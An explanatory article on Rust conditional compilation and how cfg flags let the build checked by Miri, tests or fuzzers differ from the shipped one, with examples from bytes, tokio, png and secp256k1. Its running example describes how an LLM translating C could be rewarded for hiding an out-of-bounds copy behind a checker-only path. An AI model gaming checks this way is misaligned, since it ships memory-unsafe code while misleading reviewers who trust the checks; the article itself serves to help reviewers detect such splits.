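# Conditional compilation that makes translated Rust behave differently under checkers

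## How one Rust source becomes several different programs

Many programming languages have conditional compilation, which includes or leaves out parts of a source file according to settings that apply when the program is built. In Rust, a systems programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, programmers use it mainly to support several operating systems and processors from one source. They can also use it to include different code when building for a test suite, for a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs to look for crashes or wrong results) or for Miri (an interpreter that looks for illegal memory operations). The program these tools check can therefore differ from the one people use, even though both come from the same source. This matters when a language model has translated the Rust from C, because the main reason for trusting such code is often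 that the tools found nothing wrong with it.

### Why language models translate C, and how a translation is accepted

C programmers manage memory themselves. Reading past the end of an array, or using memory after freeing it, is undefined behaviour, which means the compiler may produce any result. Attackers exploit such errors. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases, such as Microsoft's products and Android, to memory-safety problems in C and C++. Rust's compiler prevents most of these problems with rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory and which parts may borrow it. The exceptions are in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for preventing them. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C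 to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) traces how the case for memory-safe languages became American policy. The White House's cyber director encouraged the move to such languages in 2024, the security agencies NSA and CISA followed in 2025, and the defence research agency DARPA now runs a programme, TRACTOR, to automate the translation of C into Rust.

Rewriting C in Rust by hand takes a lot of work, and most automatic translators now rely on large language models. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, counted 34 systems that use a language model to write or repair the Rust and report a success rate from an automated check. Some handle substantial programs. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, used a system called Reboot to translate six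 interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C, each with 1 to 11 brief interventions from a user. The translation of one of them, mujs, eliminated buffer overflows and use-after-free errors that the C contained.

A language model can, however, produce Rust that compiles but behaves differently from the C. Every system therefore needs a gate, an automated procedure that accepts or rejects a translation based on the results of one or more tools, called checkers here. Many checkers do differential testing, which means running the C and the Rust on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The TRACTOR benchmark works this way. Okhravi and colleagues call a translation functionally correct if it matches the C program's standard output, standard error and return code on every test vector, and for a library also the state that callers can observe. They describe this definition as empirical and limited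 by the coverage of the tests. Other gates use fuzzers, symbolic execution (which runs a program on symbols standing for many values at once) or a model checker, which tries to prove a property for all inputs within some bound. In 25 of the 34 systems that Hassnain surveyed, a repair loop also runs the Rust on inputs while the model revises it, giving the model several attempts to pass. In a re-test, he found that the gates of seven systems had accepted defective translations.

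Passing can also be the aim of training. Luo and colleagues have a language model write five test inputs for each C function, run the C on them and record its outputs. During reinforcement learning, a Rust translation *R* then earns an execution reward:

- *r*(*R*) = −1, if *R* fails to compile or passes no test;
- *r*(*R*) = tests passed ÷ tests run, otherwise.

The total reward also includes a weighted, learned score for the quality of the model's reasoning. The execution reward depends only on how one compiled program behaved on a few inputs. Any such measure encourages reward hacking, which means earning a high score from a reward or test without doing the task it was meant to measure. Conditional compilation is one way to do this, because the program compiled for the checker and scored (the checked build) can differ from the one users receive (the shipped build).

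### Flags, predicates and the three ways of using them

A configuration flag, or cfg, is either a bare name such as `unix` or a name with a value such as `target_arch = "x86_64"`. Each flag is on or off for the whole compilation of a crate, which is a library or program that Rust compiles as a unit. According to the *Conditional compilation* chapter of the Rust reference, the compiler sets some flags from its own data about the build and takes others from its command line through the `--cfg` option. Source code can test a flag but cannot set one for its own crate, so the person or tool running the build makes that choice.

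Code tests flags through predicates. The simplest predicate is a flag by itself, true when the flag is on. Larger ones combine predicates with three operators:

- `all(...)` is true if every predicate in its list is true, and also if the list is empty;
- `any(...)` is true if at least one predicate in its list is true, and false if the list is empty;
- `not(...)` reverses a single predicate.

Thus `all(unix, not(miri))` is true in an ordinary Linux build, false when Miri interprets the same code, and false on Windows.

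A predicate can act on the program in several ways, which differ in how much of the source the compiler examines. The attribute `#[cfg(...)]`, placed before a function, module or statement, removes that piece from the source when the predicate is false. Because this happens before type checking, the removed code must be grammatical Rust, but the compiler will not report calls to functions that do not exist or violations of the borrowing rules. Any analysis that works inside the compiler also misses the removed code. For example, Okhravi and colleagues measure how much unsafe code a translation contains by instrumenting the Rust compiler to report each operation that requires an `unsafe` context. Such a count covers one configuration and omits any unsafe function that a flag has removed.

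The macro `cfg!(...)` expands to the literal `true` or `false`, so `if cfg!(miri) { a() } else { b() }` becomes an ordinary conditional on a constant. Unlike the `#[cfg(...)]` attribute, it removes no code, so the compiler type-checks both branches even though only one can run in a given build. Both forms can produce the same run-time difference between builds, but code under `cfg!` must at least compile in every configuration.

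`cfg_attr` attaches other attributes to code when its predicate is true. `#[cfg_attr(miri, ignore)]` on a test makes the test runner skip that test under Miri and run it everywhere else. The added attribute can also be `path`, which sets the file a module is loaded from. An example in Rust's documentation loads a module from `linux.rs` on one system and from `windows.rs` on another, and the same line with a different predicate would load a different file when a checker runs.

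### The tools and the flags they set

Miri runs a program by interpreting its MIR, the mid-level intermediate representation into which the Rust compiler translates each function, instead of compiling it to machine code. It monitors memory while the program runs. Rust's *Miri* lists what it detects: out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory, misuse of uninitialized data, misaligned pointers, data races, and (experimentally) violations of the aliasing rules, which govern when two references may point to the same memory. If Miri reports undefined behaviour, the code is definitely unsound. If it reports none, the code may still be unsound, because Miri checks only the executions it runs, on the inputs it receives. It also doesn't support most calls into C libraries or most operating-system interfaces, including networking.

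The usual fuzzing tool for Rust is cargo-fuzz, which compiles the program with extra instrumentation and feeds it generated inputs. Kani is a model checker. A developer writes a proof harness, which is a function resembling a test, and Kani tries to verify it for all permitted input values. Loom tests concurrent code that relies on atomic operations.

Cargo, Rust's build tool, adds two more sources of flags. A Cargo feature is an optional part of a crate that a user or another crate can turn on by name, and the code tests for it with `feature = "name"`. A build profile is a named set of compiler settings, including whether the flag `debug_assertions` is on. By default, according to Rust's *Profiles*, the `dev` profile turns on debug assertions and integer overflow checks, the `test` profile inherits these settings, and the `release` profile turns both off.

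| Flag | What turns it on | Crates that get it | In an ordinary release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test` | The compiler's `--test` option, which `cargo test` uses | The crate compiled as a test harness, not the libraries it depends on | Off |
| `debug_assertions` | The build profile, through `-C debug-assertions` | All crates built under the profile, except where the root manifest overrides a package | Off by default |
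| `miri` | `cargo miri` | All crates that Miri interprets | Off |
| `fuzzing` | `cargo fuzz` | The fuzz target, the project and all their dependencies | Off |
| `feature = "name"` | Cargo, when a user or a dependent crate requests the feature | The crate that declares the feature | Depends on the request |
| `kani` | Kani | The target crates and their dependencies | Off |
| `loom` | The developer, by passing `--cfg loom` | All crates compiled with that option | Off |
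| `sanitize = "..."` | The compiler's `-Z sanitizer` option | All crates compiled with that option | Off |
| Any other name | A build script, or `--cfg` on the command line | For a build script, its own package | Depends on the script or command |

The Rust compiler's *cfg.rs* contains the code that switches on `test`, `debug_assertions` and `sanitize`. According to a comment in that file, the compiler never sets `miri`, `clippy`, `doc` or `doctest`, which the tools around it supply. The compiler also issues a diagnostic when someone passes `debug_assertions` by hand, since the flag could then contradict the real setting, but not when someone passes `test` or `miri`.

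The third column matters as much as the second, because a flag can change code outside the crate being checked. The rust-fuzz project, which maintains cargo-fuzz, documents that `fuzzing` applies to the entire dependency tree, so a library deep in a program may change its behaviour even if nobody working on the program has read the library's source. Kani also applies its flag to the whole dependency tree, and it sets a separate flag, `kani_host`, for build scripts and procedural macros (code that runs during compilation and generates more code). `test` applies only to the crate under test.

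Build scripts can add any name to the list. A build script is a small Rust program, by default in a file called `build.rs`, which Cargo compiles and runs just before it compiles the package. According to Rust's *Build Scripts*, the script receives its inputs as environment variables and gives Cargo instructions by printing lines. If it prints `cargo::rustc-cfg=abc`, the package's code can test `#[cfg(abc)]`. Projects use this to adapt to the compiler or to the C libraries on a machine. But a script can read any environment variable, including one that exists only on the server where the gate runs, and the programmer can give the resulting flag any name. A search of the source for `miri` or `fuzzing` would therefore miss the difference, and Cargo does not display the script's output during normal compilation.

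When given a list of expected flags, the compiler warns about any others it finds in reachable code. In August 2026, the built-in list in Rust's *Checking conditional configurations* included `miri` and `debug_assertions` but not `fuzzing`, `kani` or `loom`, so a build has to declare those. The warning is good at catching spelling mistakes such as `feechure` for `feature`, but it doesn't show whether the code compiled with a correctly spelled flag agrees with the code compiled without it.

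### A running example

A hypothetical C function copies a record out of a buffer. The record's first byte is its header, which is supposed to hold the length of the whole record, including the header.

```c
int copy_record(const uint8_t *buf, size_t buf_len, uint8_t *out)
{
    if (buf_len == 0 || buf[0] > buf_len)
        return -1;              /* claims more than the buffer holds */
    memcpy(out, buf, buf[0]);   /* out has room for 255 bytes */
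    return buf[0];
}
```

A translator might turn it into this:

```rust
pub struct TooShort;

pub fn copy_record(buf: &[u8]) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    let claimed = *buf.first().ok_or(TooShort)? as usize;
    read_record(buf, claimed)
}

#[cfg(miri)]
fn read_record(buf: &[u8], claimed: usize) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    buf.get(..claimed).map(|r| r.to_vec()).ok_or(TooShort)
}

#[cfg(not(miri))]
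fn read_record(buf: &[u8], claimed: usize) -> Result<Vec<u8>, TooShort> {
    let mut out = vec![0u8; claimed];
    unsafe {
        std::ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(buf.as_ptr(), out.as_mut_ptr(), claimed);
    }
    Ok(out)
}
```

Suppose the function receives an 8-byte buffer whose first byte is 12. With `miri` on, it tries to take the first 12 bytes as a checked slice. The buffer has only 8, so `get` returns `None` and the function returns the error `TooShort`, just as the C returns −1. With `miri` off, the function allocates 12 bytes and copies 12 from the start of the buffer, reading the last 4 from beyond its end. This is undefined behaviour, but in practice the function will often report success and return data that includes 4 bytes of unrelated memory.

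The first version of `read_record` is a checker-only path, code that is compiled only when a checker's flag is on. Miri's clean result is correct for the program that contains this path. Miri would have reported the raw copy on this input if the build had included it.

The shipped Rust is wrong however one treats undefined behaviour in the original, because the C here checks the length and is well-defined. Hassnain counts a difference between C and Rust only where the C is well-defined. Okhravi and colleagues take the compiled C program as the reference even where its output stems from undefined behaviour, though their automated scoring currently leaves such cases out.

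`cargo test` leaves `miri` off and so compiles the raw copy. An ordinary test would therefore expose the fault if it used this input and compared the result with that of the C code, but a test that looked only for a crash might well pass. If the predicate were changed to `any(miri, test, fuzzing)`, with its negation on the second function, Miri, the crate's unit tests and the fuzzer would all run the checked slice, while the shipped build would still contain the raw copy.

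Suppose that a trainer calculates the execution reward from above by running five tests under Miri, one of which uses the malformed record. A translation with the raw copy in every build fails that test and earns 0.8. The translation with the flag shown here earns 1, and so does a translation that checks the length in every build, so the execution reward can't distinguish between those two. Group relative policy optimization, the training method that Luo and colleagues use, samples several translations of the same function, subtracts the group's mean reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three translations in a group of four earn 0.8 and the one with the flag earns 1, their normalized scores (leaving the reasoning term aside) are about −0.58 and +1.73, so a difference of one test under one checker pushes the model strongly towards the version with the flag.

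### Three situations that look alike in the source

A line such as `#[cfg(not(miri))]` is not evidence of reward hacking, because most such lines have an ordinary explanation, often that the tool cannot run the code. When Miri reaches a call into a C library, it stops with a message that this is probably not a bug in the program, and Rust's documentation for Miri recommends `#[cfg_attr(miri, ignore)]` for tests that run into its limits. These limits affect many tests. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (2025) describes a rival detector, CapsLock, which ran 10,478 existing test cases on which Miri had reported unsupported operations. CapsLock also found 8 previously unknown violations of Rust's memory rules in code that Miri could not handle. It is therefore reasonable to skip code that a tool cannot run, but the skipped code still needs some other check. Such a flag can also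 be harmless. Kani's developers advise wrapping proof harnesses in `#[cfg(kani)]` because the `kani` crate is not available in an ordinary build, and this adds a harness to the checked build without changing the functions under test.

Other differences are accidental. The feature options of cargo-fuzz apply to the small crate that holds the fuzz targets, and rust-fuzz warns that developers have to forward them to the project itself. A developer who ships a program with the feature `unsafe` on, and requests that feature for fuzzing but forgets to forward it, will fuzz the safe version instead of the one that ships. No checker reports the mismatch. An accidental difference may not even need a flag in the source, since under the default profiles an overflowing addition panics in a test and wraps around in a release.

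Some differences exist to make the code pass a check. The closest documented parallel in translated Rust is the use of attributes to silence style warnings. For example, Clippy, Rust's standard linter, warns when a program spells out 3.14159… instead of using the library's constant, and an `allow` attribute suppresses the warning. Okhravi and colleagues show one such attribute with a comment explaining that the translation has to reproduce the C program's exact value of pi. They have also seen translations that suppress warnings across a whole project, which hides problems relevant to the evaluation. Their automated metric cannot distinguish the two uses, and they acknowledge that overusing the attribute can game the count, so human reviewers have to take overuse into account.

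The same attribute or flag can serve any of these purposes, and only evidence from outside that line can show which one it serves. For `copy_record`, the flag cannot be a workaround for a limit in Miri, because Miri handles a raw copy between two buffers without difficulty. Telling an accident from a difference introduced to pass the check requires the code's history. If the repair loop's log shows that Miri reported an out-of-bounds read, and that the model's next revision kept the raw copy and added the flag, the flag was a response to the checker. Even that would not establish that the model intended to deceive. A model trained on a reward like the one above could produce the pattern simply because translations containing it had scored well. Without such a log, the source shows only that the two builds differ and that the shipped one reads 4 bytes too many.

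## cfg(miri): pointer code in the bytes and tokio libraries

Unlike the raw copy in `copy_record`, turning an integer back into a pointer causes problems for Miri. Two widely used Rust libraries compile special code for Miri for this reason: bytes, which manages buffers that several parts of a program share, and tokio, which runs programs that wait on many network connections at once. Their developers documented what they did and why, so they are good examples of a legitimate use of `cfg(miri)` and its drawbacks.

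### Provenance

In Rust, a pointer has an address and a provenance, which is permission to access one particular allocation. Rust's documentation describes an allocation as a contiguous region of memory, such as a local variable, a static variable or a block on the heap. The address alone doesn't determine whether an access is legal, so the standard library's file on raw pointers, *mod.rs*, defines validity for a given access rather than for the pointer as a whole.

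Suppose a program allocates two 8-byte buffers, with A at addresses 4096 to 4103 and B at 4104 to 4111. Moving a pointer to A forward by 8 bytes gives the address 4104, which is also the address of B's first byte. Reading through this pointer is still undefined behaviour, because its provenance covers only A. This rule lets the compiler assume that a write through a pointer derived from A leaves B unchanged, so it can reuse a value it has already loaded from B. On an ordinary processor, the compiled program keeps a pointer's address but not its provenance. Miri keeps both, so it can report the illegal read.

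An integer has no provenance. The cast `ptr as usize` returns the bare address and also exposes the pointer's provenance, so a later cast from an integer may recover it. If the program has exposed both A and B and then casts 4104 to a pointer, the result could point to the end of A or the start of B, and which one the program needs depends on what it does next. According to Miri's documentation, a tool of this kind cannot implement such casts both efficiently and accurately. By default, Miri prints a warning and continues, but it may then miss bugs involving that memory. With the option `-Zmiri-strict-provenance`, it stops at the cast.

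Programmers can often avoid the problem by using the Strict Provenance functions. For example, `ptr.addr()` returns a pointer's address without exposing its provenance. A Rust developer explains in a GitHub pull request how Miri distinguishes this from a cast that does expose it. To make a new pointer, the program starts from an existing one and changes its address, which preserves the provenance. According to a copy of the standard library's source on codebrowser.dev, these functions help tools that validate memory safety, notably Miri and CHERI, a processor design that detects out-of-bounds accesses in hardware. According to an older version of Rust's documentation, this was an extremely strict interpretation of provenance, and code did not have to conform to it. Rust permits casts from integers to pointers, so such a cast does not by itself make code wrong.

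### The two versions of ptr_map

The bytes library needs to change pointers' addresses because it stores information in them. When a program creates a `Bytes` value from a vector with no spare capacity, the value is at first the buffer's only owner, and its `data` field holds the buffer's address. When the program first clones the value, the library allocates a small record that counts the owners and stores the record's address in `data` instead. The lowest bit of `data` is 1 for a buffer and 0 for a record. This bit is already correct for records, which always have even addresses, and for buffers at odd addresses. For a buffer at an even address, the library has to set the bit when it stores the address and clear it before using the buffer.

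The function `ptr_map` makes both changes. It takes a pointer and a function `f` that turns one address into another. The source file, *bytes.rs* on docs.rs (the site that hosts documentation for published Rust packages), contains two versions. Condensed and without their type declarations, they are:

```rust
// with cfg(miri)
let old = ptr as usize;
let new = f(old);
ptr.wrapping_add(new.wrapping_sub(old))

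// with cfg(not(miri))
let old = ptr as usize;
let new = f(old);
new as *mut u8
```

Both versions first cast the pointer to an integer and apply `f`. If the buffer is at 4096 and `f` sets the lowest bit, the result is 4097. The Miri version then subtracts the old address from the new one and moves the original pointer by the difference, 1, which preserves its provenance. The shipped version casts 4097 directly to a pointer, so the pointer's provenance must come from something the program has exposed.

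Clearing the bit works the same way in reverse. The distance is now 4096 − 4097 = −1, which wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 1 in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic. Adding this to 4097 wraps around again and gives 4096. In general, for any old address *a* and any function *f*,

*a* + (*f*(*a*) − *a*) ≡ *f*(*a*) (mod 2⁶⁴),

so on a 64-bit machine the two versions always return the same address. (`wrapping_add` counts in units of the type that the pointer refers to, but for `u8` that unit is one byte.) The results can differ only in provenance. The shipped version exposes the original pointer's provenance in its first line, so the cast in its last line can pick it up again.

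In a comment above the functions, the developers explain that they would ideally use the Miri version everywhere, but that it results in worse machine code. They use it under Miri because it gives better diagnostics to people who test code that uses bytes. If Miri interpreted the cast, those people would get warnings about a line in somebody else's library, and Miri might miss an error in how their own code used the buffer. The Miri version therefore makes the check more accurate for the code around `ptr_map`, but leaves the line it replaces unchecked.

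The library's changelog on docs.rs (2023) lists the pull request mentioned in the comment under version 1.2.0 (July 2022), with the description "Make miri happy". The same words could describe a translation written to game its checks, so a commit message like this is weak evidence either way. Here, the comment and the arithmetic above support an innocent explanation.

Elsewhere in the file, the developers accommodated checkers with code that is the same in checked and shipped builds. When the last owner releases a shared buffer, the other threads must have finished with it. An atomic fence, an instruction that orders memory operations between threads, would guarantee this. The developers used an atomic load instead because ThreadSanitizer, which detects data races in compiled programs, does not support fences. A function called `from_owner` sets the buffer's pointer and length last because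 Miri's checks pass in that order. For `ptr_map`, using the same code in every build would have made it slower for every user of the library.

### The objection in issue 565

On 13 August 2022, less than four weeks after version 1.2.0, Ralf Jung opened GitHub issue 565, *Drop separate miri codepath for ptr_map when LLVM issues are fixed*, asking the developers to plan to remove the split. Jung had begun turning Miri into a detector of undefined behaviour during an internship at Mozilla in 2017. He called a separate path for Miri "always dicy", because Miri then does not check the path that programs use in production. He added that the shipped version would by then work in Miri, although with warnings about the casts.

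Jung expected the performance problem to disappear with LLVM 15, a new version of the software Rust uses to generate machine code. A maintainer replied that bytes still supported Rust 1.39 and had to keep the split while it supported compilers that miscompiled the Miri version. Others answered that they knew of no miscompilations and that older compilers would only produce slightly worse code. The maintainer accepted this and became more open to removing the split once the last few stable releases of Rust compiled the Miri version properly. A contributor later reported that the compiler had generated the same code for both versions since Rust 1.65, which introduced LLVM 15 in November 2022.

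The issue was still open in May 2024, a year and a half after this change. Both functions and the comment also appear in a copy of the source published by the database company Materialize. Support for old compilers may still be a technical reason to keep the split. The package file by Lerche and McArthur, in *bytes 1.12.0*, lists Rust 1.57 as the oldest supported compiler, and the Miri version would still produce worse code on Rust 1.57 to 1.64. But the comment does not mention old compilers, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that the performance reason no longer applies to current ones.

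Nobody in the thread reported a bug that the split had hidden. RustSec's *Integer overflow in BytesMut::reserve* (2026) describes a bug with a different cause, an addition that wraps around in release builds. Jung's objection is more about what Miri could miss after a later edit. Suppose a maintainer replaced every `ptr as usize` in the file with `ptr.addr()` but left the cast at the end of the shipped `ptr_map`. The addresses would stay the same, and ordinary tests would probably pass, but the edited lines would no longer expose the buffer's provenance. Unless some other code exposed it, the cast would have no suitable provenance to pick up, and using the resulting pointer would be undefined behaviour. Miri can detect this error, but it would interpret the other version of `ptr_map`, which would still be correct.

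### Tokio's stricter path

Tokio has a similar problem with integers and pointers, but its developers solved it in a way that makes Miri's check stricter in one respect. A program that waits for network events can give the operating system a number for each connection and receive that number back when data arrives. If the number is the address of the program's own record of the connection, the program has to turn it back into a pointer. For conversions of this kind, Tokio 1.51.3 has a module called `ptr_expose` with three operations:

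| Function | Under Miri | In other builds |
|---|---|---|
| `expose_provenance` | Stores the pointer in a map under its address and returns the address | Casts the pointer to an integer |
| `from_exposed_addr` | Looks up the address and returns the stored pointer | Casts the integer to a pointer |
| `unexpose_provenance` | Removes the pointer from the map | Does nothing |

Under Miri, the program gets back the same pointer it stored, with its provenance intact, so Miri never has to choose between allocations. The developers note that this makes tokio compatible with strict provenance under Miri but reduces performance.

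Looking up an address in the map returns an `Option`, a Rust type for a value that may be missing. The code extracts the pointer with `unwrap_unchecked`, which assumes that the value is there. If the map has no entry for the address, this call is undefined behaviour, so Miri stops and reports it. A comment confirms that the developers intended this failure. Trying to remove a pointer that is not in the map has the same effect.

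A program might call `unexpose_provenance` for a connection, free its record and then mistakenly handle a late event that carries the old address. The shipped build casts the number to a pointer, so the mistake may become visible only when the program uses the freed memory, and perhaps not even then. In the Miri build, the lookup fails immediately. This checker-only path can therefore reject a program that the shipped path would let continue, whereas the checker-only path in `copy_record` hides a fault.

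The map also has a side effect that could weaken the check. Under Miri, each of the three functions takes an exclusive lock. If thread A stores a pointer and thread B later looks it up, the lock guarantees that B sees everything A wrote before storing it. The shipped build has no such lock. If nothing else ordered A's writes before B's reads, the shipped program would contain a data race that Miri could not detect, because the lock would remove it from the Miri build. Miri's documentation describes a similar effect when one thread reuses memory that another has freed, which also synchronizes the threads and can hide data races. Tokio may well order these operations by other means, so the code would have to be checked to tell whether the race exists.

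### Skipped tests and unsupported instructions

Programmers use `cfg(miri)` in tests as well as in library code. The attribute `#[cfg_attr(miri, ignore)]` makes Miri skip a test without changing the functions under test. Miri checks only the code that the remaining tests execute. If a translation comes with 40 tests and Miri skips 12, a clean result covers only the other 28, and any function called only by the skipped tests goes unchecked. A gate that tests only whether the command succeeded will miss this. Rust's test runner prints the number of ignored tests, so a gate could compare that number with an agreed list.

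A reviewer can check whether a test needs the attribute by running the test under Miri. `cargo miri test` accepts the same options as `cargo test`, including the one that runs ignored tests. If Miri reports an unsupported operation, the attribute is justified, although Miri stops there and checks nothing after that point. If Miri reports undefined behaviour, the attribute was hiding a bug. If the test passes, perhaps because Miri has gained support for the operation since the attribute was written, the reviewer can delete the attribute.

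Because Miri stops at the first problem, a single run may not reach later tests. Rust's documentation suggests cargo-nextest, a test runner that starts a separate copy of Miri for each test and so reports a result for every test. However, Miri then recompiles the test crate each time, so *N* tests require *N* + 1 compilations, and it can no longer detect a data race between two tests.

Vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, are another good reason for separate code. Miri supports very few of the AVX-512 instructions found on some Intel and AMD processors, so a library with a fast routine written in these instructions may compile an ordinary loop under Miri instead. Miri then checks only the loop, and a wrong length in the vector routine could still cause a read past the end of a buffer. If the two should return the same results, an ordinary test on a suitable processor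 can compare them, but it may not detect an illegal read that doesn't change them.

This split can also arise without the word `miri` in the source. Rust code can test the flag `target_feature` to check whether the build may use certain instructions. A developer can turn on AVX-512 for Miri with a compiler option, which sets the flag and makes the instructions available on Miri's virtual processor. If the developer passes this option when building the program for release but not when running Miri, Miri interprets the ordinary loop while users get the vector routine. Similarly, Miri reports one processor by default, so a program that starts extra threads only on machines with several processors may never start them under Miri.

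Some uses of the flag only supply what Miri needs to start. A program built without Rust's standard library has no entry point that Miri recognizes, so Rust's documentation tells developers to add a function called `miri_start` under `#[cfg(miri)]`. If this function calls the program's real starting function, as the documentation advises, the rest of the code stays the same.

### Reviewing a cfg(miri) branch

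Since the flag has so many legitimate uses, a reviewer has to examine what each branch does, and can start by checking whether both compute the same result. For `ptr_map`, a line of algebra shows that they return the same address. Without such a proof, the reviewer can give the two functions different names, remove their flags, and call both from an ordinary test with the same inputs. For `copy_record`, a test with the malformed record would probably reveal the difference at once. Such tests cannot compare provenance, which does not exist in the compiled program.

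Some Miri paths differ from the shipped code by design, as tokio's do. A clean result from Miri carries over to the shipped path only if every execution that would cause undefined behaviour there also makes the Miri path fail. Tokio's map helps meet this condition, because a missing entry stops Miri before the program can use a bad pointer, but its lock could hide a data race by removing it from the Miri path. `copy_record` does not meet the condition.

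Another check on the shipped path in bytes is a test for Loom, the tool for concurrent code. Two threads each clone the same `Bytes` value, and the test asserts that both clones point to the original bytes. Because the flag `miri` is off in this build, cloning a buffer at an even address calls the shipped `ptr_map`. But the assertion does not check the address that `ptr_map` returns, which the library stores and later uses to free the buffer. A wrong address might crash the test at that point, but it would not make the assertion fail. Running Miri with its flag neutralized would test the shipped function more directly, and Jung's remark suggests that this would work for bytes in Miri's default mode. In strict mode, Miri would stop at the cast even though the cast is legal, so a gate that required strict provenance would reject correct code.

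The same question can come up in translated programs, because C programmers also store small amounts of information in the unused low bits of pointers. A language model that translates such code may have a good reason to write something like `ptr_map`, including its `cfg(miri)` flag. Differential testing against the C program would then run the shipped version, and a wrong address would probably cause wrong output or a crash. The tests could easily miss the provenance error from the `ptr.addr()` example, because the addresses would be correct and the outputs probably would be too. Someone would have to run Miri on the shipped function to find that error.

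## cfg(fuzzing): skipping checksums and signatures so that a fuzzer can get through

Programmers mostly use the `miri` flag to work around code that Miri cannot run or interprets poorly. A fuzzer runs ordinary compiled code, so it needs fewer such workarounds. But the checks that reject damaged or forged input also reject most of what a fuzzer generates, so programmers often remove these checks from the fuzzing build.

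### Why a checksum stops a fuzzer

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from some data and stores beside it, so that a reader can detect damage. A PNG image, for example, consists of pieces called chunks, each ending in a 32-bit checksum. If a fuzzer changes one byte of a chunk and keeps the old checksum, the two no longer match. A random 32-bit value matches with probability 1 in 2³², so a fuzzer that guesses blindly needs 2³² attempts on average. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes

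2³² ÷ 10,000 ≈ 429,497 seconds ≈ 5 days,

and the next change to the data starts the wait again.

Modern fuzzers do better than blind guessing. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation, the fuzzing engine behind cargo-fuzz intercepts comparison instructions and uses the compared values to guide its changes to the input. An optional setting counts how many bits differ between the two values and treats a count it has not seen before as progress. Two random 32-bit values differ in about 16 bits. If the fuzzer always continued from its closest attempt and flipped only bits of the stored checksum, it would need about 32 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) ≈ 108 flips to make the values match. But each count is new only once, so the setting gives little help when the data changes and the fuzzer needs another match. These techniques don't help much with digital signatures, because nobody can practically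 produce a valid one without the private key.

### The fuzzing build in C and in Rust

C programmers have had a common name for such builds since Kostya Serebryany (2016) added a macro to LLVM's documentation in the commit *[libFuzzer] document the proposed FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION*. A C macro can control which source code the compiler sees, much as a configuration flag does in Rust. LLVM's documentation gives two reasons for using this one. The first is to skip checksums, such as those in PNG files. The second is to replace random seeds taken from the clock with a fixed seed, which is 0 in LLVM's example. With a clock-based seed, the same input can take different paths on different runs, and the fuzzer fills its collection of interesting inputs with near-duplicates.

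A project can use the macro for only one of these purposes. OpenSSL's fuzzing notes, in a copy published by Flutter, describe using it to make random numbers predictable during a connection. The developers did not disable any hash checks. With predictable random numbers, they could instead store sample inputs that already contain the correct hashes.

The rust-fuzz project recommends `#[cfg(not(fuzzing))]` for code that prevents fuzzing from working, such as signature verification. A Cargo feature could also disable the check, but each library between the fuzz target and the check would have to declare and forward it. The `fuzzing` flag already reaches every dependency.

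Other uses of the flag only add code. *Integrating a Rust project*, a guide for the continuous fuzzing tool ClusterFuzzLite, suggests `#[cfg(fuzzing)]` for modules that contain fuzzing logic. It also shows how to list dependencies that Cargo includes only when fuzzing. Like Kani's proof harnesses, these additions do not change the functions under test.

### The checksum in the png library

The Rust library png decodes PNG images. Its developers describe it in the png crate's *PNG Decoder/Encoder* as free of unsafe code and fuzzed on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. The png crate defines a constant from the flag, and the png crate uses it where the decoder reaches the end of a chunk. Condensed, the code is:

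```rust
const CHECKSUM_DISABLED: bool = cfg!(fuzzing);

if val == sum || CHECKSUM_DISABLED {
    // continue with the next chunk, or finish
} else if skip_ancillary_crc_failures && !is_critical(type_str) {
    // ignore the mismatch, because the chunk is optional
} else {
    // return the error CrcMismatch
}
```

Here `val` is the stored checksum and `sum` is the calculated one. According to a comment above the constant, the developers use it only for fuzzing, and afl, another fuzzer, sets the flag automatically.

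The decoder parses most chunks before it compares their checksums, so a fuzzer can test their parsers even when the checksums are wrong. The ordinary build then stops at the wrong checksum. For example, the first chunk of a PNG file contains the image's width and height. If a fuzzer changed the width but not the checksum, the ordinary build would stop before the fuzzer could test how the rest of the decoder handles image data of an unexpected width. With `fuzzing` on, the decoder continues despite the wrong checksum.

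The drawback is that the last two branches never run in the fuzzing build. The build still calculates `sum`, so the fuzzer could find a crash in that calculation, but not a wrong result. Both builds decode a file the same way if all its checksums are correct, but the fuzzing build also accepts some files that the shipped build rejects. Skipping the checks gives the fuzzer more chances to find a fault in the code behind them. In `copy_record` with the predicate `any(miri, test, fuzzing)`, by contrast, the checked build has a length check that the shipped build lacks, and an added check can hide a fault. A crash that the fuzzer finds with a wrong PNG checksum usually matters in production too, because an attacker can calculate the right checksum and attach it.

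A library can also make the check optional at run time. The png crate's *Struct png::DecodeOptions* documents `set_ignore_crc`, which sets an option that is off by default. If the library did not also respond to `fuzzing`, one fuzz target could turn the option on and another could leave it off, and both would test the same compiled decoder. McNamara's *skip checking png block crcs when fuzzing* likewise added a variable to LibreOffice's PNG reader that controls the check. The drawback of a public option is that any program using the library can turn the check off, including by mistake.

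### Broken signatures in the Bitcoin libraries

Cryptographic libraries do more than skip signature checks, because skipping them would leave the code that creates signatures and keys as slow as before. For example, rust-secp256k1 gives Rust programs access to a C library for the kind of signature that Bitcoin uses. For fuzzing, its *secp256k1 0.33.0* release offers a "trivially-broken" scheme, which developers turn on with `--cfg=secp256k1_fuzz`.

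According to the source of rust-secp256k1, a signature in this scheme is 64 bytes long. The first 32 must equal the message and the last 32 must equal the first half of the stored public key, so a fuzzer can pass the check by copying bytes. The real C verification function is available only under `#[cfg(not(secp256k1_fuzz))]`. According to Matt Corallo's commit message in rust-secp256k1's *secp256k1-sys*, he also replaced the derivation of a public key from a secret key with a simple copy, so anyone who sees a public key in such a build essentially has the secret key.

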